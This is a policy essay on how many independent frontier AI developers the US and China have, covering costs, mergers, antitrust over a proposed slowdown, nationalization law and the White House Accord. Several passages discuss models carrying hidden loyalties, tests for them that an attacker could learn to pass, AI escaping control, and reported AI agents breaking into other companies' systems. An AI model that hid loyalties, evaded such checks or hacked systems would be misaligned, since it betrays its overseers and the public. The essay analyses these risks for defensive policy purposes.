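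China's developers trail America's, which matters in a war between the two countries. For preventing a coup at home, it matters more how evenly matched a country's own developers are. The four Chinese scores lie within four points of one another, while the five American scores span nineteen. On this evidence, China's developers are more evenly matched, though they have less computing power. Outside those two countries, *The Warring States Period* finds only one developer working at scale, Mistral in France.

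The table shows where developers stood in early December 2026. Each gap compares a developer's model, at the time of its release, with the best public model then available. Computing capacity is Epoch's median estimate for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Country | ECI score (model's release) | Gap at release | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 174 (November 2026) | 0 | 1.19 |
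| OpenAI | United States | about 174 (best public model, November 2026) | 0 | 1.74 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 166 (October 2026) | 3 | 1.58 |
| SpaceX | United States | 155 (July 2026) | about 8 | 0.62 |
| Meta | United States | 155 (April 2026) | 3 | 1.00 |
| Alibaba | China | 153 (May 2026) | 8 | no estimate |
| Z.ai | China | 153 (June 2026) | 9 | no estimate |
| Moonshot | China | 151 (April 2026) | 7 | no estimate |
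| DeepSeek | China | 150 (April 2026) | 12 | no estimate |
| Mistral | France | no score | unknown | no estimate |

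## Will costs and mergers leave only one or two?

Training a frontier model costs so much that some economists and lawyers expect the industry to shrink to one or two producers. They describe it as a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is that

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of splitting the quantity between two firms.

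The usual reason a market ends up with only one or two firms is a large fixed cost followed by a low cost for each extra unit. Suppose training a model costs F and answering one request costs c. One firm answering Q requests spends F + cQ. Two firms sharing those requests spend 2F + cQ in total, because each has to train its own model. Customers get the same number of answers either way, so the second F looks like waste.

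Vendor diversity depends on the duplication that a natural monopoly tends to eliminate, and a defence ministry has a reason to want that duplication despite the waste. Spending F a second time pays for a model trained by different people, so tampering with the first model does not also alter the second.

### Why the frontier might concentrate

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, September 2023) predicted that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, while weaker models would face strong competition. GPT-4 had cost over $100 million to train, but each answer cost very little to produce. The same model could plan holidays and check computer code, so its producer could spread the training cost over many industries.

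The law professor Tejas Narechania made a similar cost argument in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) and later developed it with Ganesh Sitaraman. They add that a popular AI product collects more data from its users, which improves the model and attracts more users. A small early lead could then grow until no competitor can catch up.

The feedback from user data is the weakest part of the case. Vipra and Korinek considered it minor compared with the cost of training. A ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when another joins, whereas a social network becomes more useful to its members as it grows. Extra data may also help a trailing company more than the leader, if each additional batch improves a model less than the one before.

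Scarce inputs are a more serious obstacle. A new developer needs many advanced chips, and Nvidia controlled about 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. The developer also needs experienced researchers, who prefer to work where the computers and other good researchers already are, so entrants often have to pay a premium to hire them from the leaders. Vipra and Korinek thought these shortages were much milder behind the frontier, where older chips and less specialised engineers are good enough.

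Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, can make entry harder still. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it invested in the company, and then began developing competing models. A supplier in that position can put pressure on a customer that is also a rival. In July 2024, the American, British and EU competition authorities jointly warned about concentrated control of inputs and about partnerships between AI firms. These bottlenecks help explain why the OECD still considers the market oligopolistic despite its many developers.

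### From one leader to fierce competition

A 2023 draft by the economists Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI as the clear leader. Their revision a year later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), found "fierce competition", with sixteen developers offering models better than the original GPT-4.

The ranking came from a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. OpenAI had the top model, followed by Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. The scores were so close that users would prefer OpenAI's model to Anthropic's only about 58% of the time. Prices had fallen until they barely covered the cost of running the models.

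The figure of sixteen shows how quickly others could match GPT-4, but GPT-4 was twenty months old by then, so the figure is weak evidence of how many were at the frontier. Market shares can also make suppliers look more independent than they are. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft had 30%, but Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models. A ministry that bought from both vendors would have relied on the same base model.

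Korinek and Vipra maintained their warning. They compared AI to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, when companies rushed into many new markets and lost heavily for years before one or a few survivors came to dominate. As the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and they could not say whether it would grow faster than costs. They also saw a risk that the leading developer would use its own AI to extend its lead.

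### The case for cheap followers

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training costs should be compared with the size of the market. They use rough figures for OpenAI: $1 billion to train GPT-5, about $5 billion to run its models for users, and more than $10 billion in revenue. Fixed costs that small relative to revenue do not shut out competitors.

Those figures still meet the definition of a natural monopoly if running costs stay constant, because one firm would spend $6 billion where two would spend $7 billion. The definition may not be met when a firm runs out of capacity, since a second firm may then be able to expand more cheaply than the first. AI companies do run out of capacity, as Moonshot did when it suspended new subscriptions in July. But Goldstein and Salib's argument is helped more by the fact that a second model adds only a sixth to the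 total cost, which customers may be willing to pay.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a company can compete with the leader without matching its spending. It can fast-follow, which means matching the leader's earlier model some months later at much lower cost. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out its research, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's published method.

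Two features of the technology make it cheap to follow the leading developers. Better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months, according to an estimate that Goldstein and Salib take from Epoch AI. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. Each further improvement in capability also takes many times more computing power than the last, so a developer that stops slightly short of the frontier avoids most of the expense.

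They answer that developers no longer depend much on user data. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires a large supply of good problems and virtual environments in which software can check the results, and a developer's engineers can build those without any customers. Training too much on what users like can even do harm, as it did with the overly agreeable GPT-4o.

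Customers also want different things from a model. Some people prefer Claude's writing and others prefer ChatGPT's mathematics, and a company may pay for both. Such preferences can keep several developers in business even when one is cheaper or better on average.

### Few leaders in a competitive market

All of this is a good reason to expect that prices won't be high, but a much weaker reason to expect many frontier developers. Goldstein and Salib themselves count roughly four firms at the top, and think that may be close to ideal for innovation, because the leaders earn enough to keep investing while the followers keep them under pressure. A business can switch to last year's model if the best one becomes too expensive, but an army that does the same may face a force using this year's.

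Cheap followers could even reduce the number of leaders. On Goldstein and Salib's figures, a market with $10 billion of revenue and $5 billion of running costs leaves $5 billion to pay for training. If each frontier model costs $1 billion, that is enough for five developers. If followers force prices down until only $2.5 billion is left, there is enough for only two. The number also falls to two if prices hold but the cost of a model rises to $2.5 billion. Customers would benefit from the lower prices and still have plenty of near-frontier models to choose from, but a state that wanted several leading vendors would be worse off.

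Goldstein and Salib imagine that in 2045 four leading companies each earn $10 trillion a year but compete so strongly that they keep only about 1% of it, or $100 billion. That money would have to cover the development of the next model. OpenAI planned to spend about half that amount on computing in 2026, though this included the cost of serving its users. If frontier development comes to cost more than $100 billion a year, the four companies could not keep paying for it without outside money.

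Their essay also leaves out vertical integration, because they wanted to analyse the market for models separately from the markets for chips and cloud computing. That is reasonable for a study of prices, but vertical integration matters more here, since a developer can have a competitive model and still depend on a rival's data centre.

Which remedies would help also depends on whether the concern is prices or the number of vendors. Goldstein and Salib list several remedies that Narechania and Sitaraman propose. Regulating AI companies like utilities could keep a single supplier's prices fair, but the armed forces would still have only that supplier. Financing competitors or creating a public alternative would add vendors, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that either would achieve much when private investors are already putting enormous sums into new developers.

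### Are costs outrunning revenue?

The number of developers the market can support depends on whether revenue grows as fast as the cost of staying at the frontier. Spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled every year over the fifteen years that Korinek and Vipra review. Google's Gemini Ultra took about $130 million of computing to train in 2023. If spending continued to triple every year, its successor in 2030 would cost around $300 billion. Korinek and Vipra note that simple extrapolation can lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, but they expect growth to slow as AI takes up a larger share of the economy.

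So far, revenue has roughly kept pace with computing budgets, at least at OpenAI. Its computing budget for 2026 was about three times that of 2025. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was over $10 billion, an annual rate of over $40 billion, which is roughly three times the $13 billion or so expected for 2025. This is limited evidence, from one company over one year, but it doesn't suggest that costs are about to force a leading developer out.

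Anthropic's losses, which exceeded its revenue in the same quarter, are more worrying. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mainly to investment in research and growth, and do not think they show that earlier models failed to pay for themselves. That may be true, but a company must keep investing in the next model to remain a frontier developer.

Dependence on investors also means that the leaders could fail together. The earlier calculation of how many vendors might remain after five years assumed that vendors leave independently of one another. If investors lost confidence in AI, Anthropic and OpenAI could run short of money in the same month. Google, Meta and SpaceX have income from other businesses, but they too might become less willing to spend it on AI. A state worried about a financial crash should therefore want at least one vendor with income from outside AI, even if its model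 is weaker.

### Who has left, and who has only changed owner

No merger has yet removed any of the five American frontier developers. When SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, it took on the people who trained xAI's models, so the number of developers stayed the same. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, a coding tool, which gives it another way to sell its models but does not remove a frontier developer. The reported merger of SpaceX and Tesla would not remove one either, though it would put more of what a state might need to buy under one owner.

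A merger between two frontier developers would concentrate computing capacity in fewer companies. Epoch AI's estimates of capacity for late 2025 give the five American companies an effective number of 4.5. A hypothetical merger of Meta and SpaceX would reduce this to 3.9, while one between OpenAI and Anthropic would reduce it to 3.0 and combine two of the three strongest developers.

Google carried out a merger of this kind internally in 2023, when it combined its Google Brain team with DeepMind, the British company it had bought in 2014. Vipra and Korinek say the main purpose was to avoid duplicated work. Because Google already owned both teams, the merger left the number of companies unchanged but reduced the number of separate groups able to train a leading model by one.

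A large company can also hire a smaller one's staff without buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the employees of Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy" and believe the rising cost of competing played an important part in them. None of the three smaller companies was a leading developer at the time, but Inflection had been on Korinek and Vipra's 2023 list of leading labs. Inflection still existed after the deal, but it had lost most of the people who could have made it a serious vendor.

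Partial ownership is harder to judge. By 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in Anthropic, which links two of today's three American leaders. Alibaba, a leading Chinese developer, had invested in Moonshot. Goldstein and Salib point out that the big technology companies do not own or control OpenAI or Anthropic outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. An investor without control can't order a company to tamper with its model, but it may be able to pressure the company by withholding money or computing power. A ministry should therefore look at the terms of the investment as well as its size.

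Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would change who owns the company but not reduce the number of developers. It would also give Anthropic another source of money, making it less likely to leave the market early. The listing should help outsiders check the company's independence, because Anthropic has already disclosed in its filing losses and spending commitments that private companies can keep private.

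New companies have entered the market, but none has reached the top recently. In 2017, Google looked like the obvious future monopolist because it had money, data centres and the researchers who had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since overtaken it. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within seventeen months it had released a model that later ranked third in the world. No American company founded since xAI is among the five frontier developers. Korinek and Vipra took xAI's rise as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could enter, but xAI later slid down the rankings, which suggests that a top position is harder to keep than to reach.

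### The proposal to slow down together

Developers can remain separate companies and still coordinate. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek noted that AI companies might collude on prices or release dates, but might also have good reasons to agree not to race to build unsafe models. They advised competition regulators to say in advance which safety agreements would be legal, a question that became urgent in 2026.

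In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in AI development that outsiders could verify. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. By late July, some OpenAI researchers had signed a petition to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shaken by a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused its own training after the breach.

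In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to make cooperation possible through a standards body or antitrust waivers. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Lehane did not expect to need a waiver, since airlines already share safety information legally (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

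On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) summarises the alleged injury as potential harm to paying subscribers. The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they do not accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns.

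The companies had some support in Congress. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill in July to ease antitrust rules for cooperation on security. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that senators had tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

The Trump administration was much less sympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, gave his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The attorney general declined to prejudge the matter. A top US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360,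 *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). But the administration dismissed the request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging" because it suspected the companies of trying to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Most of the antitrust experts polled in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. Many wanted the agencies to issue guidance, for instance by reviewing a proposed agreement before companies carry it out. One expert said that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

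### Does coordination make vendors less independent?

An agreement to delay new models does not give the companies access to one another's training. If OpenAI and Google both postpone their next models from January to March, the delay does not help someone who has hidden a secret loyalty in OpenAI's model gain control of Google's. The companies still count as separate vendors for the purpose of protecting against secret loyalties.

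The danger is greater if the companies start making other decisions together. Anthropic's refusal to support some military uses caused the Pentagon months of work, but the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. If three leading developers agreed on the same restrictions, it could lose all three in one dispute. They would then offer no more protection against a cut-off than a single vendor, though they would still count as three against tampering. The public statements about pacing don't amount to such an agreement, but regular meetings about what is safe to release could lead the companies to agree on sales restrictions too.

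Shared safety tests have a similar weakness. If every developer uses the same test for hidden loyalties, someone who learns to pass it can use that knowledge against all of them. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing what they learn about threats while still designing some of their tests separately.

Coordination might also raise or lower the number of vendors. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, called the proposal "a cartel by another name", because the biggest companies would help write rules that everyone else has to follow. Ferguson also saw it as a request for barriers to entry. Rules that cost every company the same amount would burden small companies more. But a slowdown that applied only to the leaders would give Meta and other followers time to catch up, so a state might gain capable vendors. The effect depends on whether the limits apply to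 the most powerful models or to anybody who wants to train one.

### How well have the forecasts done?

Few forecasters have put a number and a date on the survivors. Most predicted a direction, which makes it hard to prove them wrong.

| Forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vipra and Korinek, September 2023 | One or a few producers at the frontier, with strong competition behind them | Two or three leaders, with many followers |
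| Korinek and Vipra, November 2024 | Rising costs may concentrate the market, unless revenue grows as fast | xAI has dropped out of the leading group but still trains models |
| Forethought, April 2025 | The number of frontier developers will fall | All five American developers are still competing |
| Goldstein and Salib, 2026 | Cheap followers will keep up with the frontier indefinitely | Too early to judge, though the best Chinese models still trail |

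Vipra and Korinek's first forecast has held up better than their revision might suggest. They expected the market for the most advanced models to stay concentrated and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the main developers. Those companies have the three highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index in December 2026. A ministry that chose them as its vendors in 2023 would still have had the top three developers three years later, although the leader changed many times in between.

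They were less accurate in suggesting that only one frontier developer might remain. OpenAI's lead made that seem plausible in 2023, but it was gone within about a year. Many saw a two-company race in the early summer of 2026, and that view looked out of date by October. Forecasts that extend the current ranking have been poor at predicting how many leaders there will be.

So far, costs have more often made developers fall behind than leave the market. xAI and Meta fell behind but kept training models because their owners could afford to. Based on this record, the United States is likely to have two or three leading developers over the next couple of years, plus one or two weaker ones with enough money to keep competing. A fall to one would probably take something more sudden than rising costs, such as a funding crisis, a merger between leaders or a breakthrough that rivals can't copy.

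## Could governments merge, nationalize or favour developers?

A government can reduce the number of independent vendors much faster than rising costs can. It can also gain power over all of them without closing or merging any. By early December 2026 the United States had not taken over a developer or merged any of the five, though President Trump had talked about taking shares in some of them.

### Five kinds of state action

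Full nationalization would not necessarily reduce the number of separately trained models. The American government has owned two rival nuclear weapons laboratories since 1952, when it set up Livermore partly to compete with Los Alamos. If it bought OpenAI and Anthropic and kept their teams apart, an insider who tampered with one company's models would still not control the other's. Both companies would answer to the same government, however, so having two would do little to restrain a head of state.

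A centralised project would merge the developers' staff and computers and would probably produce a single line of models. It could be a state laboratory or a joint venture with private shareholders. In either case, every unit of the security forces would depend on the same base model.

In a public-private partnership, companies work with the government on a common task but keep their owners and their own models. One example is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy began in late 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. Such a partnership leaves the number of vendors unchanged unless the partners start to share a model.

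A national champion is a company that a government favours as its main supplier. The other companies survive, but they may get too little work to matter. If one of five vendors equips 70% of a force and the other four equip 7.5% each, the effective number of vendors is just under 2, and the champion equips more of the force than the other four combined.

Finally, a government can control developers through contracts and regulation without changing who owns them. The number of companies stays the same, but their independence from the government depends on what it can order them to do.

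| Form | Owner | Separately trained models | Protection against a company insider | Protection against a head of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | The state | Several, if the teams stay apart | Possible | Very little |
| Centralised project | The state or a joint venture | Probably one | Very little | Very little |
| Public-private partnership | Private | Several | Good, if the models stay separate | Some |
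| National champion | Private | Several, with one dominant | Weak if the insider works for the champion | Weak |
| Contract or regulation | Private | Several | Good | Depends on the government's powers |

### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is probably the strongest tool a president already has, although most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. It lets the government require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before anyone else's. A president could use it to give the armed forces priority access to a developer's computing power.

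It is less clear that he could make a developer supply a model it does not want to sell. The rules allow a company to refuse an order for something it doesn't normally supply. A court might have to decide whether a model without its usual safeguards is a new product or the same one with different settings.

The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. This power could reduce the number of frontier developers without nationalizing any. If an order gave the leading developer most of its weaker competitors' chips, those competitors would remain separate companies but could no longer train frontier models. The government would have to persuade the courts that the Act allows such an order.

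Other parts of the Act could help keep vendors separate. The government can offer loans and promise purchases to build up domestic production, which could pay for a second supplier. It can also demand information from companies. President Biden used that power in a 2023 order that made developers report on the training of their most powerful models, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. This defence is narrower than the exemption that AI developers sought in 2026.

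None of this allows a president to seize a company. Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not take over the steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners fairly. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's draft prospectus pointed to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. At those prices, the two companies together would cost roughly half of annual federal spending.

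Temporary control would be cheaper. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 with authority from Congress, and the government ran competing lines as one system until March 1920 while compensating their owners. A similar law for data centres could let a government merge rival developers for the length of a crisis.

### Government shares in the developers

On 5 June 2026, Trump said that the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He called this "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic stayed out. The talk surprised some of the companies (Washington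 Examiner, *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*). *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), a critical article in a conservative magazine, reports that Trump was still considering stakes in November, when fears of an AI bubble had also started a debate about bailouts.

Small government stakes in several AI developers would leave the number of developers unchanged but give them a common shareholder. How much that matters depends on the rights attached to the shares. The US government's stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, agreed in 2025, came without a board seat. That year it also received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto some of the company's decisions. One such share in each AI developer would give a president more influence over the vendors than a large passive holding would.

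A bailout could preserve vendors. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the US government took about 80% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors, and later sold its holdings. If investors stopped funding OpenAI and Anthropic, a rescue might save both from merger or closure. The danger of losing independent vendors would be greatest if the government rescued them together and combined their research to save money.

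### The case for a single project

Supporters of a centralised project usually argue first that it would help prevent the theft of model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone who copies them run the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private laboratories could not protect their weights from the Chinese state. He expected the government to bring the leading researchers into a secure national project. A single project would have fewer buildings and networks to protect, and the intelligence agencies could help.

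A merger would also end the race between American companies, each of which may skip safety tests for fear that a rival will release a better model first. For this reason, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023) that a single international institution develop the most advanced AI while member states ban such work everywhere else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person.

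Another argument is that a single project would avoid duplicated training costs and could spend some of the savings on safety research. Aschenbrenner added that a project with a secure lead over China could slow down at the most dangerous moments.

Another argument for a single project is that each additional project adds a chance of catastrophe. Suppose that each project has a 5% chance of building an AI system that escapes control and causes a catastrophe. With three independent projects, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Having several vendors raises this risk because one failure is enough, but it makes a coup harder because a plotter has to corrupt several vendors to control most of the force. People who worry mainly about losing control of AI therefore have more reason to favour one project than people who worry mainly about coups. The calculation assumes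 that every project is equally risky. Three projects could each be more dangerous than a single one because they race each other and don't pool their money, but a single project could also be more reckless than each of the three.

### Forethought's reply

Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, accept that a single project could use resources more efficiently and give thieves fewer places to attack. They are less sure it would reduce racing overall, because a faster American project might lead by so much that China gives up, or it might frighten China into speeding up.

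The security benefit of a merger is also uncertain. A merged project might employ as many people as the separate companies had, so it might not have fewer potential spies. The government may also be able to protect a handful of separate companies about as well as a merged project.

Their main objection is that a single project concentrates power. Forethought's later work on coups explains how this could happen. Outsiders would struggle to find secret loyalties in the project's models, as they would with any developer far ahead of the rest. No domestic rival would have a commercial motive to expose those loyalties.

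Exclusive access is a separate danger that exists even if the AI has no hidden loyalty. A few executives or officials could restrict the best systems to themselves, perhaps citing security. Forethought imagines such a group with millions of copies of a superhuman system working for it. The copies could break into military networks, search the constitution for legal weaknesses, or design weapons without human engineers who might alert the public. They could also advise a head of state on how to get obedient AI installed in the army. If several developers had similar systems, Congress, the courts and loyal officers could at least get equally good advice.

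The project would also be a single point of failure. A thief who copied its weights would have the country's best model, and a flaw in that model could disable every force that used it.

Despite these objections, *Should there be just one western AGI project* tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls this very uncertain. It recommends working on good versions of both arrangements rather than campaigning for either. The case against centralisation is much clearer for vendor diversity, since a state with one project cannot have several independently trained frontier models.

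### Would resale create real vendors?

Forethought advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against coups. It recommends that the project's AI follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that outsiders audit the models, training data and code. It also says that security measures should apply to senior executives as well as junior staff, and that no individual should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

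It also suggests that several organisations could sell access to the project's models. If five companies sold the same model to ministries, courts, universities and businesses, officials would find it harder to keep its abilities for themselves. More people would also study the model and might notice strange behaviour. A ministry could switch if its seller went bankrupt or imposed terms the ministry disliked.

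Resale would protect much less against a secret loyalty. If the five companies each supplied a fifth of the armed forces, the effective number of vendors would be 5 against a seller's bankruptcy but 1 against tampering with the shared model. The project's managers could also cut off all five sellers on the same day.

Forethought has discussed an "Intelsat model" for an international AGI project run as commercial infrastructure. Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned a fleet of satellites jointly with many countries, whose telecommunications bodies sold the capacity to their own customers. A customer could choose between sellers and still lose service if the satellite failed.

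Resellers would become somewhat more independent if each received the weights and trained the model further on its own computers. They could then keep working after a cut-off, but each would inherit whatever was hidden in the original model. A centralised project would protect the state better if it kept at least two teams that trained models from scratch and inspected each other's work, as the two weapons laboratories inspect each other's designs. Keeping separate teams would give up some of the savings that motivated the merger.

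### The White House Accord

The newest federal arrangement is a voluntary pact, not a merger. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI unit and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and considered a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

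The pledges remain voluntary, and the September text had no dates. The companies agreed dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can define their own oversight.

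The Accord leaves developers largely independent. It transfers no shares, merges no teams and gives the government no power to decide how a model is trained. A June executive order is similarly mild. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), it created a voluntary review in which security agencies get early access to models but cannot block a release. The details are harder to judge from outside. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework and objected that the government was getting priority access to frontier AI through a confidential process.

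The Accord could still make the vendors less independent. If all the developers hired the same auditor or used the same safety test, they would share a weakness.

The other risk comes from the task force that oversees the pledges. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs include Emil Michael, who has a large say in the Pentagon's choice of AI, and Andrew Ferguson, who helps enforce antitrust law against the same companies. In October the group told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from officials who can affect its contracts and legal troubles. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows the government is willing to punish a developer that refuses.

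### How have forecasts of nationalization fared?

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024, without giving a probability, that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That deadline has not passed, but the developers were still separate companies at the end of 2026. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The government has not merged the developers into such a programme.

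*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a quicker route. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act in late 2027 to transfer most of the weaker American developers' computing power to the leader. Existing law might therefore produce a near-monopoly within weeks, although the AI Futures Project presented the scenario as one possible future.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke's forecast has been more accurate so far. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), they expected the government to increase its control gradually through many smaller measures, without taking ownership. The early-access reviews, the Accord and the pressure on Anthropic all fit this forecast. It was also easier to get right, since almost any new rule would count as a step towards more control.

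Opinion in Washington does not currently point towards a government takeover. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Democrats won the November midterm elections but have no agreed plan for AI. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026), Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect debates about data-centre bans, legal liability, audits and even a ban on superintelligence, but do not list nationalization. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), on the grounds that a few oligarchs should not own something so dangerous. Adam Thierer had argued against it in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

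Full nationalization therefore looks unlikely over the next two years, mainly because it would need an act of Congress and a vast sum of money. A war, a devastating AI-enabled attack or a financial collapse could change that quickly. Growing informal control is more likely. Counting companies will not reveal it, because a president could gain influence over all five developers while each kept its own owners and models.

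## Can a developer that trails the leader act as a counterweight?

The United States may keep five frontier developers for years and still have only two or three near the top. Whether the others are useful as vendors depends on what a state needs them to do. A presidential guard can stop a coup without being as strong as the army. Similarly, a company with last year's model can act as a counterweight to the leader in some roles, but not in others.

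### Thresholds and contests

For some military tasks, such as guarding a gate, flying a drone or refusing an unlawful order, a better model adds little once a system is good enough. If a drone refuses to fire on parliament, for example, it doesn't matter whether another company's drone flies better.

Other tasks are contests, where the result depends on which side is better. If two teams search the same software for flaws, the first to find one can repair it or exploit it. Planning and weapons design are also contests. A side whose model was good enough to win last year may lose this year if its opponent now has a better one.

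Progress in AI can turn a threshold task into a contest. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Cotra expects that people will need AI to fix software flaws as fast as other AI finds them, and perhaps police drones to stop killer drones. A guard system that reliably stops human intruders may fail against new machines designed by the leader's AI.

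Hacking is the most important contest because it can undo success at everything else. A drone's refusal gives no protection once an attacker has replaced its software. Forethought warns that a small group with a large advantage in hacking might find many flaws in many different systems at once. Having separate vendors would then protect a state much less, because the attacker would not need a flaw common to all their systems.

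### What can make up for weaker AI

A trailing vendor can compensate for less effective drones with greater numbers. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled battles in which every unit on each side can fire at any unit on the other. In his model, a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If the leader's drones are 2.5 times as effective, the follower needs about 1.6 times as many (the square root of 2.5) to match them. Real battles are more complicated than this model, and greater numbers do not protect against hacking, since one flaw can disable every drone that shares it.

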